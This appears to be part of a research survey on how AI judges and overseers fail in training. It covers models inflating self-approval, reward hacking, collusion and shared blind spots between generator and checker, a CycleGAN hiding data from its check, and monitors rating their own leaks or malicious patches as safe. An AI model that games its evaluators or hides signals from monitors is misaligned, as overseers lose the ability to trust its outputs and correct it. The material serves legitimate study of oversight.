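Even with the judge frozen, the correlation between its scores and the outside scores fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the generator drifted. Chen and Pan tried updating the judge between rounds on new pictures it had labelled itself. Each update helped briefly, but the best correlation in each round fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds.

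Text models can also fool an unchanged copy of themselves. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3 models answer school mathematics problems without writing out their reasoning, judge their own answers, and train on the results with DPO. The 4-billion-parameter model's approval rate for its own answers rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%. A copy of the original judge accepted 89% of the trained model's wrong answers, compared with 65% of the wrong answers the model gave before training. The judge's weights were the same both times, so the wrong answers must have become more convincing.

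### From one bad update to a collapse

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analyse how bad scores could damage the judge through the shared weights. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss that trains the answers, and $h$ the gradient of a loss that measures how badly the model judges. An update moves the weights by $-\eta g$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $g \cdot h$ is positive, a small enough update reduces both losses, so learning to answer also improves the judging.

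Now suppose that unreliable scores distort g until $g \cdot h \le -\gamma$ for some positive γ. The judging loss then rises by at least

$$\eta\gamma - \frac{M}{2}\,\eta^2\,\lVert g\rVert^2$$

where M limits how quickly h can change as the weights move. This is positive whenever $\eta < 2\gamma / (M\lVert g\rVert^2)$, so a small update of this kind always makes the judge worse.

Both results cover a single update on a fixed batch of data. The second assumes that the gradients conflict and doesn't prove that inaccurate scores cause the conflict. It also doesn't prove that a damaged judge makes the conflict larger at the next update, which a theorem about collapse would require. Zhu and colleagues leave the analysis of many updates to future work.

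Their experiments do show damage building up over several rounds. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on safety questions with DPO, using GPT-5 as the reference judge. At the start, GPT-5 approved 89.9% of the model's answers and agreed with 84.8% of its verdicts. They then lowered that agreement by randomly reversing some correct verdicts.

| Initial agreement with GPT-5 | Change in approved answers after three rounds (percentage points) |
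|---|---|
| 84.8% (no verdicts reversed) | +2.3 |
| 80.6% | +0.3 |
| About 76% | −6.1 |
| 72.1% | −13.3 |
| 17.0% | −78.3 |

In a control experiment, the model made the same first update, but a frozen judge scored the later rounds. Starting from 72.1% agreement, the self-judging model lost another 12.8 points after the first update, and the model with the frozen judge lost 0.1. Nearly all the harm here came from the judge changing, whereas in Chen and Pan's experiment most of the harm occurred even with a frozen judge. The difference may come from the kind of error, because randomly reversed verdicts give a generator no pattern to learn.

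*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simpler kind of self-reward over many training steps, in which a model samples several answers and rewards those that match its own majority. Training was stable with 128 problems or fewer but led to reward hacking with 512 or more. In the worst cases of such training, a model ends up giving the same answer to every problem.

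Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the effect of the number of problems with a simplified model. Each problem has two possible answers, and the model's leaning on problem i is

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

where $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone and v is a bias that all the problems share, such as a preference for a particular number. With N problems, each $u_i$ receives 1/N of the training, while v receives some from every problem. Adding problems makes the separate leanings firm up more slowly, which gives a shared bias more time to take over. Collapse occurs once N exceeds roughly

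$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 G}$$

where δ is the size of the random bias at the start and G is larger when the model begins less certain.

In Ding's simulations, the threshold was $\lambda^2 N G \approx 2.6$. If the model starts out 62% sure of its preferred answer on each problem, G is about 0.51, and the limit is about 127 problems for λ = 0.2 and about 507 for λ = 0.1. In a small Transformer, removing the shared bias prevented collapse and restoring it caused collapse again, but runs collapsed more often than the theory predicted. The analysis covers voting, so it doesn't supply the theorem missing from Zhu and colleagues' account, but it shows how a small shared bias can grow over many updates until it determines every answer.

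### Small doses of ground truth

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, gave school mathematics problems to Qwen3-4B-Base and asked it, "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to "Yes", and the training loss treated that reward as a constant. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching a model trained on the true answers. A judge updated along with the generator worked about as well as a frozen copy.

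With much longer training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising, and adding three other models as judges did not prevent this. The written reasoning became increasingly formulaic and less related to the problem. Some responses repeated the final answer over and over, and others used phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

Showing the judge the true answer on 10% of the training problems kept accuracy stable. With 1%, accuracy declined only slightly. For a set of 10,000 problems, 1% would mean finding 100 true answers.

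It is surprising that so few answers were enough. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that these answers anchor the judge's idea of correctness, but the loss doesn't train the judge on them directly. Part of the explanation may be that the reward is the logarithm of the judge's probability of "Yes". Suppose a stock phrase raises that probability for a wrong answer from 90% to 99%. The reward rises by ln(0.99/0.90), or about 0.1. If the judge can see the true answer, it might give "Yes" a probability of 99% for a right answer and 0.1% for a wrong one, a reward difference of 6.9. If this happens on 1% of problems, the average difference over all problems is 0.07, close to the gain from the phrase.

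If the reward were the plain probability, the same comparison would be 0.01 against 0.09, and 1% might be too little. Standard GRPO would also shrink the large penalties because it divides by each group's standard deviation, a step that Rentschler and Roberts left out. So the 1% figure may not hold for other reward formulas. They also tested it only on problems with whole-number answers.

Chen and Pan's fix also relies on outside information. They let the judge change with the generator for 250 steps, then locked it and had the three outside models score one picture in sixteen. With locking alone, the GenEval score was 0.449, below the untrained model's 0.495. Adding the outside scores raised it to 0.544. It reached 0.602 when the judge also scored noisy versions of each picture and the program chose which pictures to send to the outside models. When a different outside judge scored every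 picture, the GenEval score was 0.560. The outside models are proxies too, but the training did not use GenEval.

### When self-judging has worked

Self-judging does often work. Rentschler and Roberts' model tripled its accuracy before anything went wrong. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments without tampering, Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 86.6% to 90.1% on the safety questions. These gains were measured against true answers or by a separate judge, so leniency can't explain them.

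A model's gain can still be larger than what the judge taught it. Ding notes that even random rewards have improved some base models, so part of a base model's early progress may not depend on accurate scores. He et al. argue that rewards based on a model's own confidence or votes strengthen the preferences it already has. This helps when the model tends to be confident about the right answers, but in their experiments the gains eventually reversed.

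Self-rewarding training also requires a model that judges its own answers fairly well from the start. Llama-3.2-3B agreed with GPT-5 on only 71.8% of verdicts, and its share of approved answers fell from 88.6% to 45.4% after three rounds of ordinary self-rewarding training. Zhu and colleagues also attacked this model in two ways. The share fell to 39.9% when they put the questions it was worst at judging first, and to 32.1% when they added misleading text to the prompts, so most of the loss happened without any attack. The level of agreement needed varied with the model and the task.

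Self-judging is also safer when the generator is usually right. If A is the generator's accuracy, and $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are again the judge's false-acceptance and false-alarm rates, the share of answers passed exceeds the share that are right by

$$(1-A)\,\rho^+ - A\,\rho^- \;\le\; 1-A$$

Zhou points out that the gap between approval and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. When Qwen3-4B answered without reasoning, the gap reached 0.74 out of a possible 0.79. When it could reason and started from an accuracy of 84%, the gap was 0.09. Chance also matters, since approval became inflated in only three of five runs with Gemma-3-12B.

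A judge can do better if it first works out its own answer. When told to recompute the answer and reject if uncertain, Qwen3-4B still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers after training. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%. Zhou then trained a generator with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the generator's answer. That judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, which prevented inflated scores, but the generator's accuracy barely changed.

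This protection depends on whether the judge can solve the problem. On programming tasks, Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 programs written by a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Writing a solution first reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's overestimate of the chosen programs from 0.38 to 0.23. When the 1.7-billion-parameter model judged its own programs, the same step increased the overestimate from 0.59 to 0.64, because most of the solutions it wrote first were wrong.

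## Collusion and shared blind spots between generator and checker

If the checker has its own weights, updates to the generator can't accidentally change it, but the two models can still fail together. Training may have led them to something like collusion, or they may make the same mistakes. Fixing one of these problems does little to fix the other.

### The owner, the inspector and the worker

Economists worked on this problem in human organisations first. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, considers an owner who hires a worker to make parts and a supervisor to inspect them. The owner sees only that the parts arrive. The supervisor reports how many parts in a sample are faulty, and can forge evidence to understate that number.

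If the owner can see every payment, an easy solution is to pay the supervisor a fixed salary, which leaves the supervisor no reason to lie, and to pay the worker less after a bad report.

Hidden payments between a worker and a supervisor can undermine supervision. Suppose the worker gets a bonus of 100 for a clean report, and the supervisor finds faults. If the worker secretly pays the supervisor 40 to hide them, the worker is 60 better off, the supervisor is 40 better off, and the owner has paid a bonus for faulty parts. The owner could remove the gain from lying by offering the supervisor 100 for reporting faults. But then the pair collects 100 whether or not the parts are faulty, and if they share the money, neither gains from better parts. Tirole concludes that the supervisor in this example is useless and the owner would not hire one.

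That conclusion holds only if the owner never learns anything about quality. If customers sometimes return faulty parts, the owner can tie the supervisor's pay to returns, which gives the supervisor a reason to be strict. Known correct answers to some of the training problems can give an AI judge the same incentive.

Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, also consider a deal made before the inspection, in which the worker pays the supervisor not to monitor. This should be harder to uncover afterwards than a deal to hide a fault, because a supervisor who has found a fault may have left some record of it.

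In AI systems too, collusion must reward both the generator and the checker while defeating the check. When a generator fools a judge with fixed weights, the judge receives no reward, so this is exploitation rather than collusion.

### Deals, habits and shared mistakes

In deliberate collusion, each side understands what the other will do and expects to gain from it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) describes a worry from earlier work that a monitor might recognise an action as coming from another copy of itself and choose not to report it.

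Two models can develop a joint habit without any such understanding. If training rewards them together, any pattern that raises both rewards can become more common, just as a single model's tricks can.

A generator and checker share a blind spot when they judge in similar ways, perhaps because they learned from similar text, and so accept the same errors. This involves no coordination between them, and the checker isn't rewarded for accepting the errors.

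Three interventions help to distinguish collusion from shared blind spots. A developer can change what the checker gains from its verdicts, alter the generator's output in a way that keeps its meaning but would destroy any hidden signal, or replace the checker with one that never trained with this generator.

| | Change the checker's payoff | Cut the channel | Swap the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
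| Deliberate deal | Stops once both sides know it no longer pays | Stops if it needs a signal | Stops, unless the new checker makes the same deal |
| Joint habit | Fades with further training | Stops if it needs a signal | Usually stops |
| Shared blind spot | Continues, unless training teaches the checker something new | Continues | Continues |

Swapping in a new checker can wrongly suggest collusion, since the new checker may reject the work only because it lacks a flaw that the generator exploited in the old one. To test for collusion, the developer can show the same outputs to a copy of the old checker saved before joint training. If that copy also accepts them, the generator probably exploited a flaw that was already there. If only the trained version accepts them, training the checker contributed to the problem.

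### When failure is easy to check

A joint habit doesn't have to involve a wrong verdict. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, trained one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, both to write programs and to compare pairs of its own programs. The generator earned 1 for a program that passed all its tests and 0 otherwise. The verifier gave each program in a pair a score v between 0 and 1, and earned

$$r = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i\in\{A,B\}} \mathbb{1}\big(|v_i - y_i| \le 0.2\big)\,\big(1-|v_i-y_i|\big)$$

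where y is 1 if the program passed its tests and 0 if it didn't. The first factor means that a score more than 0.2 from the truth earns nothing. Without this cutoff, the verifier learned to give every program a score near the middle, which was always worth half the reward. DeepSeek's first formula for its proof verifier had a similar weakness. This is overseer reward hacking, and the generator plays no part in it.

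Singh and colleagues describe an "empty solution loop" that can arise when the verifier trains on pairs in which both programs are wrong. The generator may start to write blank or obviously broken programs, which the verifier easily recognises as wrong. The verifier scores them near 0 and earns a high reward.

Suppose honest attempts at a hard problem succeed 5% of the time, so the generator's average reward is 0.05, and the verifier's average reward on a pair of these attempts is 0.6. If both rewards count equally, the total is 0.65. Blank programs give the generator 0 and the verifier 1, for a higher total of 1.

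The fix was to train the verifier only on pairs that contain at least one correct program. Blank programs then earn nothing in either role. Honest attempts still earn 0.05, plus 0.6 on the roughly 10% of pairs that qualify, for an average of about 0.11.

It's less clear how the verifier's reward affects the generator, because this kind of training normally rewards each piece of text only for its own score. The shared weights are one possible route. When every attempt at a problem fails, the generator's own reward is 0 whether an attempt is honest or blank. Training in the verifier's role could then change what the generator writes, and nothing would counteract the change, especially as Singh and colleagues used no drift penalty. They describe the loop in a few sentences without figures, so it is hard to judge how easily it occurs.

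Neither swapping the verifier nor measuring its accuracy would expose this loop, because the verifier's verdicts are correct and any competent replacement would agree with them. The signs of trouble are that fewer programs pass their tests and that the habit fades when wrong pairs no longer earn reward.

The repair may have a drawback, because the verifier never trained on pairs of two wrong programs. If a model writes 16 programs and only one is correct, 105 of the 120 possible pairs are of this kind. The finished system still solved more problems at the first attempt than a model trained only to write programs, by 2.9, 2.7 and 8.7 percentage points on three benchmarks. These gains don't isolate the effect of the repair, but they show that joint training can help when tests determine both rewards.

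### A message hidden in a map

*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) reports a joint behaviour that did depend on a hidden signal, in a system of two image networks. One network drew a street map from an aerial photograph, and the other drew a photograph from a map. They were trained on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps, unpaired. Training favoured outputs that looked like real maps and photographs, and penalised any difference between an original photograph and the version rebuilt from its map. The penalty was meant to make the map show what was in the photograph, because the second network had to rebuild the photograph from it.

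An ordinary street map doesn't contain enough information to pass that check, because it doesn't record details such as the colour of a roof or the position of every tree. Yet the rebuilt photographs were almost identical to the originals. One original showed black dots on a white roof. The map showed the roof as plain grey, but the dots reappeared in the right places in the rebuilt photograph. The map-drawing network had stored the missing details in the map as a faint, fine-grained pattern, which the researchers could see once they boosted the local contrast.

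They then disrupted the channel by altering the map. Random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, too faint for a person to notice, changed the rebuilt photograph almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise changed the photograph far less, which suggests that most of the information was in the fine pattern and not in the visible map.

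Chu and colleagues could make the photograph-drawing network produce any picture they chose by adding a faint pattern to almost any map, and the pattern needed became fainter as training went on. They interpret this as cooperation, since the photograph-drawing network was becoming more sensitive to the kind of signal that the other network was learning to send.

The actual check is a comparison with the original photograph, so neither network is quite an overseer. A closer parallel to oversight would be a model that writes summaries and a second model that rates each summary by trying to rebuild the full document from it. If training rewarded both for accurate rebuilding, they might learn to store facts in the choice of synonyms, and the summaries would score well without being more informative to a reader. The equivalent of the JPEG test would be to have a third model paraphrase each summary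 before the second model sees it.

Language models would probably find such a code harder to learn. The map-drawing network received detailed information about how each pixel affected the rebuilt photograph, whereas reinforcement learning on text often gives only one score for a whole answer. So the experiment shows that two networks can develop a hidden code nobody intended, but it is weak evidence about how soon a generator and a judge would.

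### Errors that many models share

Models can share blind spots before any joint training. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. In one set of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed among the three wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

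Models from the same company or built on the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more, even across companies and architectures. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this. If the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly appear to share an error, and such questions make up a larger share of an accurate model's apparent mistakes.

Suppose a judge answers each question itself and accepts any answer that matches its own. On the questions the generator gets wrong, the judge is also wrong 30% of the time. If a third of those wrong answers match the generator's, the judge accepts 10% of the generator's errors. If 60% match, it accepts 18%. When Kim and colleagues used strong models as judges this way, each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. It also underestimated stronger models,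 because it marked their right answers wrong when its own answer was different.

Training can enlarge a shared blind spot. When Zhou's small Qwen model trained on its own verdicts, it approved more of its answers without getting more of them right. The gap between approval rate and accuracy is $(1-A)\,\rho^+ - A\,\rho^-$, where $A$ is the generator's accuracy, $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong answers the checker accepts, and $\rho^-$ is the share of right answers it rejects.

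In one run, A stayed near 0.2 and the false-alarm rate near 0.04, but the false-acceptance rate rose from 0.65 to 0.91. The gap grew from about 0.8 × 0.65 − 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.51 to about 0.8 × 0.91 − 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.72. Almost all the increase came from wrong answers that the judge now accepted. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, approval did not become inflated.

The generator may only have been exploiting one particular judge. To test this, Zhou gave the same answers to judges that were not used in the training.

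| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

Every judge accepted a larger share of the wrong answers than before, though the rise was much smaller for Llama. These figures come from the mildest of three runs. Averaged over all three runs, the panel that required the three families to agree accepted 65% of wrong answers after training. The wrong answers that passed had become shorter on average, and they looked like tidy solutions with arithmetic errors and no odd formatting.

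### Why more votes help so little

Adding judges works best when their errors are unrelated. If three judges each independently accept half of the wrong answers, all three will accept only 12.5% of them.

Now suppose all three respond to how plausible an answer looks. Each accepts 90% of the plausible wrong answers and 10% of the implausible ones, and their verdicts are otherwise independent.

| Share of wrong answers that look plausible | Accepted by one judge | Accepted by a majority | Accepted by all three |
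|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 50% | 50% | 36.5% |
| All | 90% | 97% | 73% |

When half the wrong answers are plausible, a majority vote is no better than a single judge. If training teaches the generator to make all its wrong answers plausible, the vote becomes worse than a single judge.

Zhou states this more generally. Let s be the plausibility of a wrong answer and $q_i(s)$ the chance that judge i accepts it. If every $q_i$ rises, or at least never falls, as s increases, then

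$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_i q_i(s)\Big] \;\ge\; \prod_i \mathbb{E}\big[q_i(s)\big]$$

The left side is the chance that all the judges accept a wrong answer, and the right side is what that chance would be if their errors were unrelated. The problem extends beyond unanimous votes, because answers that look more plausible pass at least as often as less plausible ones under any voting rule where an extra acceptance can't turn a pass into a rejection.

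In the experiment, the panel failed mainly because training against one judge had raised the false-acceptance rate of all three, and related errors added only a little. After training, the judges accepted 91%, 57% and 92% of the wrong answers, so the panel would have let 47% through even if their errors had been unrelated. It actually let 55% through, hardly better than the 57% for Llama alone. Related errors mattered more in a test on programs that involved no such training. Three judges unanimously accepted 16% of the wrong programs, 2.4 times the rate expected from unrelated errors, although two of the judges were Qwen models.

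Zhou used the panel as the reward, training a generator to satisfy all three judges at once. The share of the generator's wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, accepted 56% of the wrong answers before this training and 85% after it. The generator's accuracy didn't change.

The argument assumes that every judge responds to the same signal. A judge that runs a program or looks up a cited source has other evidence, so adding one could help where adding another judge of plausibility would not.

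### Answering before judging

A judge can also get other evidence by solving the problem itself. Zhou's judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when it was only told to recompute, but 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer first. The judge could see the generator's answer in both cases.

If a judge commits to an answer without using the generator's, and accepts only a match, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-acceptance rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems:

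$$\rho^+ \le 1 - (\text{judge's accuracy on the problems the generator got wrong})$$

Qwen3-4B could solve about 93% of the problems, so if it had recomputed each answer independently, it would have accepted at most roughly 7% of the wrong answers. It accepted 71.9%, so the answer it was shown must have influenced its verdicts. Having the judge commit to an answer first also worked for a Llama judge, raising the gap between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers from 8 to 91 percentage points.

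The two judges differ in more than the order of their work. Under the new rule, a match with the judge's own answer decides the verdict, so the judge no longer has to weigh the generator's argument. In a repeat with a Gemma generator, the judge that solved the problems also had up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge had 256, so some of the improvement there may come from longer reasoning.

The set-up also favoured the repair because Zhou's generator answered without reasoning, so it failed on many problems that the same model could solve as a judge. A generator that can reason will mainly get harder problems wrong, and a similar judge is likely to fail on many of those too. If errors become more alike as models improve, as Kim and colleagues' data suggest, the repair's protection could weaken further.

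Suppressing reasoning also made the original problem look worse than it might be in practice, although the judge still accepted 54% of the few wrong answers from a generator that could reason. The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, and the test of having the judge commit to its own answer first used 128 problems, each with a single number as its answer. This method has no obvious equivalent for essays, because a judge can't write down the right essay and look for a match.

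### Do judges favour their own work?

Developers sometimes choose a judge from another company because they expect a model to favour its own answers. Much of the evidence for this bias comes from cases where a judge picks its own answer over a better one. But a judge that couldn't solve a problem may also be poor at comparing answers to it, whoever wrote them.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. They replaced the judge's inferior answer with an inferior answer from another model, kept the better answer the same, and asked the judge to choose again. Self-preference is then the difference between the two results:

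$$\Delta = P(\text{picks its own worse answer}) - P(\text{picks another model's worse answer})$$

On competition mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B did not appear to favour its own wrong answers. It chose them 33% of the time, about 5 percentage points less often than it chose other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answers 54% of the time, 20 points more than in the control, though it had only 20 wrong answers to test.

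Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the earlier findings were no longer statistically significant. Some models, particularly the larger Qwen ones, still showed self-preference. Asking judges to reason first did not reliably reduce it.

Roytburg and colleagues attribute most of the apparent self-preference bias to uncertainty on hard problems. This means many judges were not favouring their own answers, but they still chose worse answers over better ones. A developer who replaces such a judge with another company's model may get the same false acceptances. Some of the apparent noise in a study of self-preference could therefore be a shared blind spot.

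In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored as about equal in quality. They measured how often a model chose its own answer whichever order the two came in, and subtracted the rate at which it chose an arbitrary answer from a pair written by other models. Of 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. The differences ranged from +31 percentage points for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

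These figures may partly reflect stylistic preferences. A judge that likes short lists and also writes them would choose its own answers more often even if it didn't know who wrote them. Making the judge compare the answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then take a majority vote, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average in the models where it was large.

Khullar and colleagues had models rate their own code patches and other actions in two settings. In one, the rating request followed the action in the same conversation. In the other, the researchers presented the action in a new conversation, as something the user had supplied. Models tended to rate the same action as safer and more correct when it appeared as their own earlier turn. In one test, this made a monitor five times as likely to approve a patch that followed malicious instructions hidden in the code.

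The effect was strongest for bad work, so it also made the ratings less informative. When a model rated its patches in a new conversation, its ratings separated correct patches from incorrect ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch in the turn after writing it, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single turn. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own previous action.

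Deliberate collusion is an unlikely explanation, although this resembles a monitor covering for itself. Telling the model that it had written the patch typically changed its score by less than half a point out of ten. The larger effect came from presenting the patch in the model's own turn of the conversation. Khullar and colleagues conclude that failures resembling collusion can occur in models that are not scheming, so such a failure is not decisive evidence of scheming.

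Moving the action to a new conversation avoids the problem, but the model then has to process the text again. The experiments used short, simple tasks, and it's unclear how large the effect would be after an agent has worked for hours. The effect is easy to miss because when a model rated patches written by another model, its AUROC was 0.99 even if the patch appeared in the rating model's own turn. A developer who tests a monitor on stored examples, and then asks it to review its own work in the same conversation, would expect an AUROC of 0.99 but get one closer to 0.9.

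## What generative adversarial networks show about training both sides

A fixed overseer gives the generator time to find the overseer's flaws. An obvious remedy is to keep training the overseer too, with its own weights and a reward that opposes the generator's. Much of what researchers know about this kind of training comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce realistic images. GANs can work very well, but they are hard to train.

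### A contest between two networks

A GAN has two parts. The generator turns random numbers into a picture, for example of a face. The discriminator receives a picture, either from the generator or from a collection of real photographs, and estimates the probability that it is real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The two networks play the game

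$$\min_G \max_D \; V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim \text{noise}}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

where x is a real picture, z is the random input, G(z) is the picture the generator makes from it, and D is the discriminator's probability. V is high when D is near 1 for real pictures and near 0 for generated ones. The discriminator's updates raise V, and the generator's updates lower it.

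For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

where the two p's are the probabilities of x among real and generated pictures. If some kind of picture makes up 3% of the photographs and 1% of the generator's output, the best discriminator gives it 0.75. If the generator matches the photographs exactly, D* is 1/2 for every picture and the discriminator can only guess. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator can do no better than this against the best discriminator.

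They also proved that training reaches this end state, but only under conditions that real networks don't meet. The discriminator has to reach its best response before every generator update, and each update has to change the generator's probabilities directly, which the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) calls updating in function space. In practice, training changes weights, each of which affects many pictures at once, and the discriminator gets only a few updates between generator updates (Goodfellow and colleagues used one).

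### Why the two sides can miss the target

A game with two numbers shows what can go wrong. One player controls x and wants to make xy small, while the other controls y and wants to make it large. At x = y = 0, neither can gain by moving alone, so this is the equilibrium. If both follow their gradients at the same time with step size η, x becomes x − ηy and y becomes y + ηx. The squared distance from the equilibrium is then

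$$(x-\eta y)^2 + (y+\eta x)^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2)$$

Every step therefore takes the players further away. With η = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% per step, and the distance itself grows tenfold in about 460 steps. Smaller steps slow the growth but don't reverse it.

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) describes a tiny GAN that behaves the same way. Every real data point is 0, the generator always outputs one number, and the discriminator is a straight line through zero. With the simplest loss, this is exactly the xy game. When the generator's output is too high, the discriminator's line becomes steeper and pushes the output down. The line is steepest when the output reaches 0, so it pushes the output past 0. When the two networks took turns updating instead of updating at the same time, they circled the equilibrium without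 getting closer.

Something similar can happen with language models. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained a discriminator to distinguish human-written stories from a model's. The discriminator relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories swung widely during training. In the xy game, x would be the model's excess length and y the discriminator's penalty for length. When the excess reaches zero, the penalty is still large, so the stories keep getting shorter.

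These cycles come from the update rule, and other rules avoid them. One remedy penalizes the discriminator for being steep, which changes the second update to y + η(x − γy), where γ is the strength of the penalty. For γ below 2, the squared distance changes by an average factor of 1 − ηγ + η² per step. With η = 0.1 and γ = 1, the average decrease is 9% per step.

Mescheder and colleagues proved that such penalties also make much more general GANs converge, provided that training takes small steps and starts near the equilibrium, and that the generator can match the data. The penalty can apply to the discriminator's steepness at real pictures (R1) or at generated ones (R2). With R1, they trained stable generators on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, where training without the penalty quickly collapsed. Adding random noise to the pictures also made the tiny GAN converge. Wasserstein GANs use a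 different loss and limit the discriminator's steepness. On the tiny example, they didn't generally converge when the discriminator got a fixed number of updates per generator update, although one version has worked well in practice.

The extragradient method has each player take a trial step, then compute the real step from the gradients at the trial position. In the xy game, this multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is below 1 whenever η is. *Revisiting Stochastic Extragradient* (2019) proves convergence for a wider class of such games if the steps are small enough. *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (2025) shows that plain gradient descent-ascent also works if the players sometimes step backwards. In the xy game, if the y player moves the wrong way on one step and the x player does so on the next, the two steps together multiply both numbers by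 1 − η².

### Collapse, forgetting and a discriminator that wins too easily

A GAN can also lose variety, a failure called mode collapse. Suppose the real data contain the ten handwritten digits in equal numbers, but the generator writes only 1s. The best discriminator then gives any 1 a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or about 9%, of being real, and any other digit 100%. Until the discriminator is updated, the generator can get a perfect score by writing only 7s, and a balanced mix of the other nine digits would score no better. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that the generator can collapse if it trains too much between discriminator updates.

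After the switch, the discriminator learns to reject 7s and may forget what it learned about 1s. *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018) conjectures that this forgetting lets a collapsed generator return to a kind of picture the discriminator no longer recognises as fake. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, found that discriminators forget earlier fakes even though the real data never change, and that this can prevent convergence. One precaution is replay, which means saving old fakes and mixing them into the discriminator's later training.

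The discriminator can also become too good too soon. If it gives a generated picture a 0.01 probability of being real, then log(1 − D), which the generator is trained to minimise, hardly changes when the picture improves slightly. Its slope with respect to the discriminator's log-odds is only 0.01 in magnitude. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested having the generator maximise log D instead, which has a slope of 0.99 at the same point. Similarly, in GRPO, the generator learns nothing from a group of answers if the overseer rejects all of them.

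### A run that improved and then went wrong

In *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading*, Bismuth, Mohl and colleagues (2026) followed a discriminator through both the useful and the harmful part of a training run. They started with a model that had learned to simulate trading in Google's shares by continuing the stream of orders one message at a time. Small errors built up, so the simulated market drifted away from a real one. The researchers trained a discriminator, which they call a critic, to tell real sequences of 500 messages from simulated ones, and trained the model to score well with it. As a hidden check, they used a benchmark that compares 21 statistics of real and simulated markets, such as the time between messages.

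Three pilot runs of 50 steps followed roughly the same course.

| Stage of training | Discriminator's AUROC | Errors on the hidden check |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.62 | Starting level |
| Steps 15–25 | Falling to 0.51 | 16% to 22% below the start at their lowest, then rising |
| Later, up to step 50 | Back up to 0.64 | About the starting level in two runs, 25% above it in one |

The discriminator's AUROC was nearly the same at the beginning and the end, but for different reasons. At first it detected the original model's compounding errors. By the end, according to Bismuth and colleagues, it was detecting a model that had learned to exploit the discriminator and whose reward was still rising as its realism fell.

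Oddly, the discriminator became easier to exploit while it was getting better at spotting the model's output. One possible explanation is that the model overshot, as in the xy game, because the discriminator's remaining preferences could have carried it past the most realistic point. The researchers used an R1 penalty, which should damp such swings, but the convergence proof covers gradient updates, and no gradient could pass through the simulated exchange. They instead tried small random changes to the model's weights and moved towards those that scored well. When they tried more changes per step, the best checkpoint tended to come earlier, perhaps because the model was improving faster while the discriminator got no extra updates.

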